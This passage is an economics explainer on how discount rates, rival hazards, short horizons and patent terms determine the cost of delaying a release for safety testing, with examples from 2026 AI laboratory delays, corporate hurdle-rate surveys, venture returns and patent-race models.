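# Discount rates, impatience and the cost of safety delays in technology races

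## How extra testing time becomes a cost

A developer that has finished a new system can release it now or test it for another month first. The extra month may reveal a fault that would have ruined the product, the company or people outside it. But it also delays everything the developer expects to earn, and may let a competitor get ahead. Economists measure the cost of the delay with a discount rate, the monthly or yearly rate at which an actor reduces the value of a payoff for arriving later. The higher this rate, the more a developer loses by waiting, which partly determines whether competing developers can take the time to be careful.

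AI companies faced versions of this choice in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a delay of about six weeks, with the possibility of more. Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay 2026) described a delay to training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson 2026) described a later public release and limits on employees' use of the model. Either would be a safety delay, meaning extra time that a developer spends on testing or other safety work before developing a technology further or releasing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,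 Part 2*, the essay behind the announcement, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". These losses differ because a company can still collect delayed revenue later but may not regain a lost lead.

A technology race is a competition in which firms, laboratories or states gain from being first to develop, deploy or control a new technology. Some models of such races represent safety as slower progress. In the model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a careful developer needs 100 rounds to finish a task, while a careless one works 1.5 times as fast and finishes in about 67. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave human players the same trade-off in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where a safe move took them one step forward and an unsafe move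 took them one and a half. Care takes time in these models, so the loss from being careful depends on what that time is worth.

### What a month is worth

The present value of a future payoff is the sum that an actor would accept today in its place. It is usually smaller than the payoff, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. For a payoff W that arrives after a delay D, the formula is

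present value = W × e^(−rD)

where r is the discount rate, D is in years if r is a yearly rate, and e is the constant 2.718. The term e^(−rD) is the discount factor for that delay, the fraction of its full value that the payoff keeps.

At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, a delay of one month gives an rD of 0.15 divided by 12, or 0.0125, and a discount factor of 0.988. The delay therefore costs about 1.2 percent of W, or $124 million on a payoff of $10 billion. The 15 percent is only an example, since firms, investors and governments use widely different rates, and the cost is almost proportional to the rate.

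| Discount rate per year | One month | Six weeks | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 15 percent | 1.2% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| 30 percent | 2.5% | 3.4% | 13.9% | 25.9% |

*Share of a payoff's present value that a delay costs, from the formula above.*

Many textbooks use yearly steps instead and divide by 1 + r for each year of waiting. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, give both versions. The choice hardly matters for delays of a few months. At a rate of 15 percent, a one-month delay reduces present value by about 1.2 percent with either method.

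The formula covers only the cost of postponement, assuming that the developer's whole stream of earnings starts a month later and is otherwise unchanged. It excludes the testers' wages and any earnings lost because customers sign with someone else during that month.

### When the month pays for itself

The developer can weigh the 1.2 percent of value it loses by waiting against the effect of testing on the chance of disaster. If a disaster would wipe out its whole stake, the extra month is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of losing that stake by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

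With a stake of $10 billion and a 5 percent chance of disaster, releasing now is worth $9.5 billion on average. If a month of testing lowers the chance to 3 percent, waiting is worth 0.97 × 0.988 × $10 billion, or about $9.58 billion, and the developer gains some $80 million by testing. If the month only lowers the chance to 4.5 percent, waiting is worth about $9.43 billion and the developer loses nearly $70 million, because the reduction in risk is too small to make up for the delay.

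This version of the rule is an approximation that works when the risk is small. Write p₀ for the chance of disaster on immediate release and p₁ for the chance after testing. The exact condition is

p₀ − p₁ > (1 − p₁) × (1 − e^(−rD))

At a 50 percent chance of disaster, the developer needs an improvement of only about 0.6 points to justify the delay. The risk already halves the expected value of the stake, so a delay reduces that value by less.

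Many dangers build up over time instead of striking at the moment of release. Economists model these with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here the event is an accident that destroys the payoffs, and its rate is the disaster hazard. In an example from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the probability of disaster within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11 percent.

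The chance of surviving a cumulative hazard H is e^(−H), which has the same form as the discount factor, so the two can be combined by adding their exponents. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a firm that multiplies each future profit by e raised to minus the sum of the discounting and the cumulative hazard up to that date. Making a profit 1 percent less likely to survive therefore lowers its present value as much as delaying it long enough to lose 1 percent to discounting.

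The break-even rule is also simpler, and exact, when risk is expressed as cumulative hazard. A delay is worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard by more than rD, the discount rate times the length of the delay. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives this condition for AI laboratories that all move at one agreed speed. At his assumed discount rate of 3 percent a year, they should accept another month of delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by more than 0.0025. A laboratory racing against others requires a much larger cut.

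But waiting can also be dangerous, because a developer may already be running the model it is trying to make safe, as Anthropic's limits on employees' use suggest. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares the benefit of learning with the exposure cost. The benefit of learning is the safety knowledge gained in a month multiplied by the future hazard that this knowledge will reduce. The exposure cost is the hazard from keeping the present model in use during a month's pause. A pause lowers the risk only if the benefit of learning is larger than the exposure cost.

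Gan works this through for a scenario in which AI development at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of ending in catastrophe. With safety research at its usual level, a month's pause at the start removes about 0.12 of cumulative hazard, which far outweighs the loss from a month's delay at any ordinary discount rate. Later pauses are worth less, and just before month 16 their value turns negative, because by then the current model is dangerous and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. The inputs are one forecasting group's judgments and Gan's own assumptions, so the dates mean little in themselves. But the underlying reasoning, that a month of testing is worth most while most of the danger still lies ahead, applies more widely.

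### When outsiders bear the harm

So far the developer has counted only its own stake. In the earlier example, a month of testing lowers the chance of disaster from 5 to 4.5 percent and costs the developer nearly $70 million. If a disaster would also do $90 billion of damage to other people, that month saves them $450 million on average, so the test is worth running overall even though the developer loses money. For the developer alone, a month of testing breaks even if it lowers the chance of disaster by about 1.2 percentage points. For the developer and outsiders combined, a reduction of about 0.12 points is enough. Any test whose effect lies between those figures is worth running, but the developer has no financial reason to run it. Liability law can narrow this gap by making the developer pay for the damage, but only up to the amount it can afford.

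Race models often leave this harm out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits. They note that firms would hold back more readily if they also counted the losses to society. Even the agreed speed in Gan's model is the best one for the laboratories, not for the public.

Outsiders can also lose from a delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes this point about AI that could cure disease and slow ageing, since some 170,000 people die every day while the world waits for it. Suppose that the product in the example would bring the public $90 billion of benefits, and that a disaster would destroy those benefits as well as causing the $90 billion of damage. The month of testing now saves the public about $0.9 billion in expected losses. At a discount rate of 15 percent, it also costs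 them about $1.1 billion in postponed benefits, so they too would prefer an immediate release. At 3 percent, the delay costs them only about $0.2 billion, so they would prefer the test. Counting the public's interest favours more testing when the harm to outsiders is large relative to the benefit they are waiting for, or when they discount at a low rate.

### Four reasons for haste

At least four motives for refusing the extra month of testing can make a developer look impatient, and the formula above describes only some of them.

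The simplest reason to mind a delay is a preference for having things sooner. Frederick and colleagues reserve the term "time preference" for this, and use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including uncertainty. They trace the habit of merging the two to Paul Samuelson's 1937 model, which combined every motive for haste into a single rate. Earlier writers had kept the motives separate. John Rae observed in 1834 that sailors and soldiers spent freely, and that people who had lived extravagantly in unhealthy climates became thrifty once they moved somewhere safer. The move gave them a better chance of living to enjoy their savings, so they could have become thriftier without any change in their tastes.

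Preferring earlier payoffs does not always lead to haste. Bostrom accounts separately for the risk of dying before the technology arrives, so his discount rate reflects only a pure preference for the present. If life after the launch of superintelligent AI would be longer but no better, a higher discount rate always makes the best launch date later, because the extra centuries are far away and the risk of a fatal launch is close. If life afterwards would be much better, a higher rate can make the best date earlier. A start-up that earns nothing until release resembles the second case. A company with large profits from existing products is more like the first, since a disaster would take away income it already has.

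A high cost of capital works through the same formula. A firm's cost of capital is the return that its lenders and shareholders expect. If they expect 15 percent a year, each month without revenue costs the company about 1.2 percent of the payoff, even if its founder would happily wait ten years. Only the preference for earlier payoffs and the cost of capital are discounting in the strict sense, because both reduce the value of a late payoff even when it is certain to arrive and nobody else can take it.

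A developer that fears a rival is afraid of losing some or all of the payoff to someone else, and it can feel this fear in full even if its discount rate is zero. Fudenberg and Koh describe the excessive risk-taking in *Racing to Ruin* as arising even among patient firms, and Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a race to deploy that does not depend on how the players discount. These models do not measure how patient real companies are, but they show that a developer's discount rate cannot be inferred from its speed. The possible remedies also differ, since a binding agreement among competitors would ease the fear of being overtaken but would not change the cost of capital.

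A deadline, real or perceived, is a date after which success will be worth much less. Discounting reduces the payoff by a similar share for every month of delay, but a deadline has almost no effect until a delay pushes the release past it, when nearly all the payoff may be lost. A short product life has a milder effect of the same kind. If a newer model will replace this one next autumn regardless of when this one launches, a month of testing removes a month of sales rather than postponing it. For a product with ten months on the market, that is about a tenth of its revenue, eight times the loss from discounting at 15 percent a year.

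## The discount rates that firms, investors and governments use

The 15 percent in the earlier examples is close to the rate that large companies report using. A company deciding whether to fund a project usually compares the expected return with a hurdle rate, the lowest return it will accept. Finance textbooks recommend a hurdle rate equal to the cost of capital, because a project that earns more than investors could get elsewhere at the same risk makes them richer. On average, companies set their hurdle rates several percentage points higher than that.

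### What companies report

The most detailed evidence comes from conference calls, in which managers answer questions from analysts and investors. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) draws on transcripts of some 400,000 calls held between 2002 and 2021. Research assistants read the 74,000 paragraphs that contained both a percentage and a term such as "hurdle rate". They recorded a hurdle rate only when a manager explicitly stated it as a required return, and they also recorded each company's own estimate of its cost of capital. In early 2014, for example, the software company Intuit gave its cost of capital as 9 to 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate as 15 percent.

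The resulting dataset contains 2,728 hurdle rates from 1,284 firms. The rates average 15.7 percent a year, and nine in ten lie between 8 and 27.5 percent. The firms' own estimates of their cost of capital average 8.4 percent. Most of the firms are large and about 60 percent of the observations are American, so the figures describe established listed companies better than start-ups. The stated rates seem to guide decisions. When a firm raised its hurdle rate by 1 percentage point, its investment rate fell by about 0.8 points over the following year.

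The gap of 7 points between the two averages overstates the extra return that companies demand. Many companies leave head-office costs, such as the cost of planning and administering a new store, out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle rate to make up for them. In the 15 percent of observations where Gormsen and Huber could be certain that the forecasts included all such overhead, the average hurdle rate was 11.5 percent, about 3 points above the cost of capital. Those firms may differ from the rest in other ways, but the part of a hurdle rate that covers overhead is unrelated to when a payoff arrives.

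The adjustment matters when a hurdle rate is used to calculate the cost of a delay. A month's delay reduces a payoff's present value by 1.3 percent at a rate of 15.7 percent, by just under 1 percent at 11.5 percent, and by 0.7 percent at the average cost of capital.

Companies also change their hurdle rates slowly. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) estimates that the average gap between US firms' hurdle rates and their cost of capital grew from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, as capital became cheaper and most firms did not lower their hurdle rates to match. When the same firm reported hurdle rates up to two years apart, the two rates differed in fewer than one in five cases. After three to four years, they differed in about a third. Over that period, a 1-point change in the cost of capital went with a change of only about 0.25 points in the hurdle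 rate.

Around 70 percent of firms had revised their estimate of their own cost of capital within two years, so ignorance does not explain the gap between that cost and their hurdle rates. Many managers argued on the calls that a stable hurdle rate serves investors because it stops executives from expanding the company just to make it bigger. Competition seems to limit the gap, which widened after 2002 mainly at firms with more market power. A company under heavy competitive pressure may therefore have an ordinary hurdle rate even if it is in a great hurry.

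Cheaper capital is therefore unlikely to make companies much more patient within a few years. The effect would be small even if hurdle rates followed the cost of capital exactly, because a fall of 2 percentage points in the rate reduces the cost of a month's delay by less than 0.2 percent of the payoff.

### Why hurdle rates are so high

Economists had noticed high hurdle rates long before the conference-call data. Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, surveyed chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies in the autumn of 1990. The executives' average hurdle rate was 12.2 percent after adjusting for inflation, well above shareholders' average return over the previous half-century. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011), in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, convert this to 17.8 percent before adjusting for inflation,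 using the inflation of about 5 percent a year that people then expected. In their own survey, which 127 chief financial officers completed in October 2003, the average was 14.8 percent, also before adjusting for inflation.

The 2003 survey suggests that such high rates have a cause other than impatience. Most respondents named their company, so the researchers could calculate those firms' cost of capital from public data. It averaged about 8 percent, roughly half the average hurdle rate. Firms with high rates also do not seem desperate for early income. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, found that these firms tended to have little debt and a lot of cash.

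They attribute these high rates to a shortage of managers and skilled staff. A company that can run only a few projects at once does better to reject a good one if a better one may come along next year, and a high hurdle rate has that effect. The executives' answers support this, since those who reported such constraints added a larger premium to their cost of capital, as Matsa and Jagannathan explained in Jessica Love's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (2017). Firms that had trouble raising money added a smaller one. On this account, a high hurdle rate can be a sign of patience, because the company is waiting for a better project.

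A later survey of 306 finance executives, reported in the magazine CFO (2017), showed a similar pattern, with an average hurdle rate of 13.6 percent and an average cost of capital of 10.6 percent. Even the hurdle rate understated their reluctance to invest, since only about a fifth said that their company pursued every project expected to beat it. The most common obstacle, named by half of the executives, was a shortage of management time and expertise.

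The averages also combine companies with different practices. In AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026), a survey by an association of finance professionals, 62 percent of organisations used their cost of capital as the standard hurdle rate and 38 percent set a higher one. Some of those that set a higher rate wanted a margin for risks specific to a project.

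The appropriate discount rate for a developer considering another month of testing depends on whether the testing ties up staff needed for other work. If a small team can test the finished product while everyone else moves on, the company mainly loses the return on its money, and the cost of capital is the right rate. If the same engineers and managers must stay with the product, the next project also starts late. The premium for scarce staff then reflects a real cost of delay, although the company could reduce that cost by hiring more testers.

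### What venture capitalists require

Investors in young companies require much higher returns. Venture capitalists who judge investments by their yearly return require 31 percent on average, while early-stage investors require 33 percent and late-stage investors 29 percent. Bhagat (2014), in *Why do venture capitalists use such high discount rates?*, gives a range of 30 to 70 percent and reports that 50 to 70 percent is common for start-ups. If these figures measured how much investors dislike waiting, a month's delay would reduce the value of a start-up's payoff to its backers by between 2 and 6 percent.

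Most of the difference from corporate rates comes from the chance of failure. Investors typically apply the required return to what a company will be worth if it succeeds. Many companies pay nothing, so the successful ones have to earn enough to cover the losses. Bhagat works this out for a venture with two stages, each lasting one period. The investor pays at the start and receives a payoff at the end of the second stage with probability p, and otherwise receives nothing. Suppose that the investor would discount a successful project at 15 percent in the first stage and at a risk-free 5 percent in the second. To break even on average, the investor needs a return r* on the successes such that

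(1 + r*)² = (1.15 × 1.05) / p

When the chance of success falls from 60 percent to 40 percent, r* rises from 42 percent to 74 percent, even though the investor's attitude to waiting stays the same.

Using r* to price a delay would therefore be a mistake. If a successful company will be worth W, its expected present value is p × W × e^(−rT), where T is the time until the payoff. Another month of testing increases T but does not change p, the probability of success, so the value falls by 1.2 percent, as it would for any payoff discounted at 15 percent. An investor who used the 42 percent rate would put the loss at about 3 percent, because that rate includes a failure risk that the extra month did not add. The higher figure is justified only if waiting itself makes failure more likely, for instance because the start-up runs out of cash.

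Bhagat lists other reasons for high required returns that also have little to do with delay. Venture capitalists want to be paid for the time they spend advising the companies they fund. They also correct for founders' optimism, with good reason, since they report that fewer than 30 percent of their companies meet projections. One other reason does concern time, because investors want compensation for having money tied up in a stake they cannot easily sell before the company is bought or goes public.

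Realised returns suggest how much of the required return is a cushion of this kind. *On the Return to Venture Capital* (Jovanovic and Szentes, 2007) cites earlier work in which venture capitalists behave as if they discounted at 30 to 50 percent. In most of the estimates it collects, venture investments earn between 2 and 5 percentage points a year more than their risk would justify. One estimate exceeds 30 points, so the matter is not settled, but the lower figures fit Bhagat's explanation well.

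### Official rates for public projects

Governments publish discount rates so that officials can compare the costs and benefits of roads, regulations and research programmes on the same basis. These are usually real rates, which exclude inflation, so they look misleadingly low next to the nominal rates that companies use. With inflation at 2 percent, a real rate of 3.5 percent is equivalent to a nominal rate of about 5.5 percent.

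The UK Treasury adopted a standard discount rate of 3.5 percent in the 2003 edition of the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending. Two percentage points of this reflect the expectation that people will be richer in future and so gain less from an extra pound. One point allows for catastrophes that could wipe out a project's benefits. Only the remaining half point is a preference for having things sooner. Anyone who uses the full 3.5 percent and then makes a separate deduction for the risk of disaster may be counting some of the same dangers twice.

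In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal spending and rule-making, told agencies to calculate the effects of regulations at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate approximates the rate at which households trade present for future consumption, and the higher one the pre-tax return on private investment. In November 2023 OMB replaced these with a default of 2 percent (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). That change has since been reversed, and OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, which explains how agencies should count savings under a deregulation order, again refers to a requirement to use both 3 and 7 percent.

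Guidance on public investment has followed a similar course. In April 2025 the agency's director, Russell Vought, revoked the 2023 guidance and reinstated a 1992 circular with a default real rate of 7 percent (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Much lower rates apply when an agency chooses between leasing and buying, or looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought 2026) sets these rates at 1.1 percent over three years, rising to 2 percent over twenty years or more.

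Delaying a public benefit worth $10 billion by a month therefore costs about $9 million at the lowest of these rates and $58 million at the highest. Neither sum would make a government refuse a month of useful testing. But the official rates are instructions for analysts, and a government that feels political urgency about a technology may be much less patient than they imply.

### A high rate and a short horizon

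Some managers have a different reason to avoid delay, because they are accountable only for results before a certain date. Unlike a discount rate, this short horizon excludes everything after the cut-off from the calculation, even if the manager values every month before it equally.

Suppose that a product will earn the same amount every month for many years, but its manager counts only the next 24 months. A one-month delay removes one of those months, or 4.2 percent of what the manager counts. The company's owners, who discount the earnings at 15 percent a year, lose 1.2 percent of their present value. Even at a discount rate of 40 percent, the loss would be smaller than the manager's. A manager who counts only the current quarter would lose a third.

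Horizons of this length appear to be common. In a 2013 survey of executives and board members, McKinsey (2014) found that 79 percent felt the most pressure to show results within two years. Such short horizons may partly be a reasonable response to uncertainty. Graham (2022) reports in *Presidential Address* that companies regard their internal forecasts as reliable only about two years ahead.

The best-known evidence that short horizons change decisions comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), a survey of 401 financial executives. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55 percent would delay starting a new project for the same reason, even at a small cost in value. Many feared how the share price would react to a missed target.

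A high discount rate does not easily explain the second answer, because putting off a valuable project also puts off its payoff, which an impatient executive would want to avoid. This executive cares about which side of the reporting date the costs and revenues fall on. Such pressure can discourage safety testing, which adds to this quarter's costs and may move the first sales into the next. But once a release has slipped past the reporting date, another few weeks of delay may matter little to the executive. The answers describe what executives said they would do, so they are better evidence that the motive exists than of how much value it destroys.

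### Cancer trials and the patent clock

For pharmaceutical companies, the fixed date is the expiry of a drug's patent, and the delay comes from testing the drug. A company normally patents a drug before the main clinical trials begin, and the patent lasts 20 years from filing. Each additional year of trials therefore leaves the company one year less to sell the drug without competition from copies. The law allows some extensions, but they do not fully make up for a long trial.

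*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines this question in cancer research. To show that a drug prolongs life, researchers usually have to follow patients until enough of them have died, which takes much longer when the disease is at an early stage. The paper compares a three-year trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread with an 18-year trial in men whose cancer had not. Across cancers, it finds less research on drugs for patients likely to survive longer, and very little on prevention.

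Differences in scientific opportunity could produce the same pattern, so the economists looked for cases in which patients live long but trials are short. Blood cancers such as leukaemia qualify, because researchers can often judge a drug by its effect on blood cells or bone marrow without waiting to measure survival. For these cancers, companies do not neglect patients with better prospects in the same way. The tilt towards short trials was also stronger in privately funded than in publicly funded research. The economists estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

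Their model separates two possible causes, excessive impatience and the fixed patent term. In the prostate example, if a company files its patent as a trial starts, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves two. Even a company with a discount rate of zero would lose 88 percent of those sales by choosing the longer trial. If the law instead gave every drug 17 years of protection from approval, that company would lose nothing by waiting the extra 15 years, while a company discounting at 10 percent a year would lose 78 percent of the present value of its protected sales.

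Impatience and the fixed patent term both lead companies to avoid long trials, so a count of trials cannot show how much each contributes. Starting the patent at approval would remove the fixed term's penalty on long trials but leave impatience unchanged. Accepting an early measure of whether a drug works would help with both by letting the company reach the market sooner, provided that the measure predicts survival.

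### What the rates imply for a delay

The table applies the present-value formula to four rates from this range, again assuming that a delay postpones the whole payoff without shrinking it.

| Discount rate per year | Where such a rate occurs | Two weeks | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | UK public projects | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 percent | Cost of capital or a modest hurdle rate | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
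| 15 percent | Average stated corporate hurdle rate | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| 40 percent | Return that venture capitalists require from a risky start-up | 1.5% | 3.3% | 18.1% |

*Share of a payoff's present value that a delay costs. At 40 percent the method matters slightly: compounding once a year gives 2.8 percent for one month.*

Discounting alone is rarely enough reason to reject a delay of a few weeks. Under the break-even rule, two weeks of testing that reduce cumulative disaster hazard by 0.01 are worthwhile at any discount rate below about 26 percent a year, and nearly all the corporate rates that Gormsen and Huber recorded are below that. A one-month delay would reduce the present value of the payoff by a tenth only at a rate of about 126 percent a year, well above the 74 percent that Bhagat derives for a venture more likely to fail than succeed.

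A longer delay of six months lowers a project's present value by 7 percent at an ordinary corporate hurdle rate and by 18 percent at a venture capitalist's rate, enough to rule out a test that would find little. A company may also reasonably refuse even a two-week delay if it expects the testing to change nothing. But when a developer rejects a month of clearly useful testing as too expensive, its discount rate is unlikely to be the main reason.

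## What a possible rival adds to the cost of waiting

A more likely reason is that a competitor may launch first. Suppose a developer has a finished product worth W to whoever releases it first and nothing to anyone else. A rival is working on the same product, and the developer does not know when the rival will finish. Another month of testing delays the payoff and creates a chance that the rival gets it instead.

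### The rival as a second discount rate

A hazard rate can describe the arrival of a competitor as well as an accident. Call this rate the rival hazard, h, and suppose first that it is constant. Divide the delay D into many short steps of length d. The developer gets through each step without losing the race with a probability of about 1 − hd, and through all of them with a probability of (1 − hd) multiplied by itself D/d times. As the steps become shorter, this product approaches e^(−hD). A developer that is still ahead then collects W, which is worth W × e^(−rD) today, and one that has lost the race collects nothing. The expected present value of waiting is therefore

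e^(−hD) × W × e^(−rD) = W × e^(−(r + h)D)

A developer with discount rate r and rival hazard h loses exactly as much by waiting as a developer with no rival and a discount rate of r + h, which is called the effective discount rate. Any other constant hazard that would destroy the payoff during the wait also adds to this rate. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, the game has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. Their analysis uses the equivalence to treat this chance as a discount factor of 0.8, although the players may not be impatient.

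If the discount rate is 10 percent a year and a rival will need a year on average, so that h is 1, a one-month delay gives an exponent of 1.1 divided by 12, or 0.092, and costs 8.8 percent of the payoff. Without the rival, it would cost 0.8 percent. On a payoff of $10 billion, the rival raises the cost of the month from $83 million to $876 million. The rival hazard is larger than this discount rate whenever the expected wait for the rival is less than ten years.

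The loss is smaller if the developer that finishes second still earns something. If it keeps a share s of the payoff, the effective discount rate is roughly r + (1 − s)h. With s at one half, that is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 a year, and a month's delay reduces the value of the payoff by 1 − e^(−0.6/12), or about 4.9 percent. The exact figure is 4.8 percent, because the developer can lose half the payoff to the same rival only once.

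| Expected wait for the rival | Loser gets nothing | Loser keeps half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 28.9% | 14.8% |
| 6 months | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| 1 year | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 years | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 10 years | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| No rival | 0.8% | 0.8% |

*Share of a payoff's present value that a one-month delay costs at a discount rate of 10 percent a year.*

The hazards of several independent rivals add up, so two rivals that each need a year on average pose the same threat as one that needs six months on average. How much the loser keeps is often a matter of judgment. In his model of the race to artificial general intelligence, Tan sets the second mover's payoff close to zero, reasoning that the winner would gain lasting dominance over everyone else. For a product that customers can buy from two suppliers, the right-hand column is probably more accurate.

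The rival also changes which tests are worth running. Under the break-even rule, a month of testing at this discount rate is worthwhile only if it cuts cumulative disaster hazard by more than 0.008 when there is no competition, or by more than 0.092 when a rival is expected in a year and the loser gets nothing. If $10 billion is at stake and the month lowers the chance of disaster from 5 to 3 percent, a developer without rivals gains about $120 million by testing, while one facing this rival loses about $650 million. In Gan's calibrated model of AI laboratories, too, the contest for the prize accounts for most of the difference between what racing laboratories and coordinated ones require.

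### The patent-race models

The same sum of rates appears in the models of patent races that economists built around 1980. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms pursue the same invention. Each pays for its research at the start, which gives it a constant chance of success per unit of time. The first to succeed wins a perpetual stream of profits, and the others get nothing.

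Write g for a firm's own hazard of success, h for the combined hazard of its rivals, and W for what the stream of profits is worth at the moment of discovery. The firm wins at date t if it succeeds at that date and no rival has succeeded before. The chance of this is proportional to g × e^(−(g + h)t), and discounting multiplies the prize by e^(−rt). Adding up over all dates gives

value of a place in the race = gW / (r + g + h)

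from which the firm subtracts its initial spending. If the firm and its rivals each have a hazard of 1 a year and the discount rate is 10 percent, the place is worth 48 percent of the prize. Doubling the discount rate to 20 percent lowers this to 45 percent. Doubling the rivals' hazard lowers it to 32 percent.

Such a race is memoryless, because a constant hazard means that a firm with three years of research is no closer to success than one that has just started. This assumption is unrealistic but convenient. A firm that suspends its research for a month is in the same position afterwards as before, provided no rival has won in the meantime. A pause of length D therefore multiplies the value of the firm's place in the race by e^(−(r + h)D), the same factor that applies to a finished product.

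In their reply to Loury, also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed the timing of the costs. In their model a firm spends x a year until somebody succeeds, and its place in the race is worth (gW − x) / (r + g + h), minus any fixed cost. This change reverses one of Loury's main results. When firms commit all the money at the start, as in Loury's model, extra rivals make each firm spend less because they reduce the chance that the spending will bring a return, but when a rival's success also ends the firm's own spending, extra rivals make each firm spend more.

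In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) let firms vary their effort over time and gave a reward to imitators. She applied the discount rate only to research costs. The present values of the winner's prize and the imitator's reward do not depend on when success comes. She made this assumption so that the incentive to invest would come from the possibility that a rival succeeds first. Discounting alone therefore gives a firm a reason to postpone spending, because later costs weigh less and the prize does not shrink. Effort rises as the race approaches a fixed date at which all the firms give up. The model is useful for studying how the fear of rivals affects effort, but it cannot show how impatience for the prize affects speed.

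Ulrich Doraszelski later discounted both costs and rewards and removed the end date, and each firm's effort became constant. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, writes the value V of a place in the race as the solution to

rV = g(W − V) + h(L − V) − c

where L is what the loser receives and c is the cost of research per unit of time. The left side is the return the firm would require on an asset worth V. The right side is the expected gain from winning, plus the expected change from losing, minus the cost. If L is below V, a rival's success hurts the firm. If imitation is so easy that L is above V, a rival's success is good news, and firms would rather let someone else do the work.

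In one of his numerical examples, the winner takes everything, and two firms each do about twice as much research as would be best for the pair. In another, the loser can copy the invention at once and for free, and each firm does a little more than half as much as would be best for the pair. A developer whose competitors could easily copy its work may therefore be slow for reasons other than patience or care.

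These models also give all competitors the same discount rate, as do many later ones, including the one in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* (Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin, 2002), so they do not show what happens when a patient developer races an impatient one.

### Improving a product before release

Most patent races stop at the moment of discovery, whereas a developer considering another month of testing has already made its discovery. The closest model to its situation is the one that Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, use to study when firms apply for patents. After a breakthrough, a firm's invention keeps gaining value as the firm works on it, quickly at first and then more slowly. The firm can patent at any time and end the race. It cannot see whether a rival has also had a breakthrough. It should keep working as long as

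growth in value > running cost + rW + h(W − L)

The terms on the right are the cost of waiting, and the last is the expected loss from a rival patenting first. For a product worth $10 billion, with a discount rate of 10 percent, a rival hazard of 1 a year and a loser who keeps half the value, they total $6 billion a year before running costs. Each month of further work must therefore add $500 million to the product's expected value to be worthwhile. Without the rival, $83 million would be enough. Testing, like any other improvement, can meet this requirement, because it can make the product less likely to fail.

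Hopenhayn and Squintani recall that Alexander Graham Bell, who knew that others were working on a telephone, rushed to file his patent application before he had finished the invention. Elisha Gray filed notice of a competing claim on the same day. They also fit an extended version of their model to figures from the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. In the model, the best research time for society is 43 percent longer than the time firms take. Weakening patents until the industry supports two firms instead of four raises welfare by 46 percent, mainly because firms with fewer rivals wait longer. Weakening patents without changing the number of firms raises welfare by only 5 percent. The economists could not observe how fast a new seed variety gains value and had to choose growth rates that reproduced the other data, so the results only illustrate how large the effect could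 be.

Competition does not always make firms hurry too much. Each firm ignores the money its rivals spend while the race goes on, which pushes it to wait longer than is best for society. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect premature patents mainly where research is cheap and breakthroughs come quickly.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) applies similar reasoning to scientists who compete for priority. In one of its examples, publishing a result has a fixed cost of 1, and the benefit starts at 1 and grows for as long as the scientist works on it. If the benefit grows by 5 percent a year and the scientist discounts at 10 percent, she should work for nearly 14 years before publishing when nobody else is in the field. If a competitor makes such discoveries at a rate of one a year, the best waiting time falls to about 11 months, because the competitor's rate is added to the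 discount rate in the formula.

### Short product lives and growing markets

The cost of a month's delay also depends on how profits develop after the launch. The 0.8 percent from discounting is the whole cost only if sales follow the same path after launch whatever the launch date, for instance because customers take time to adopt the product.

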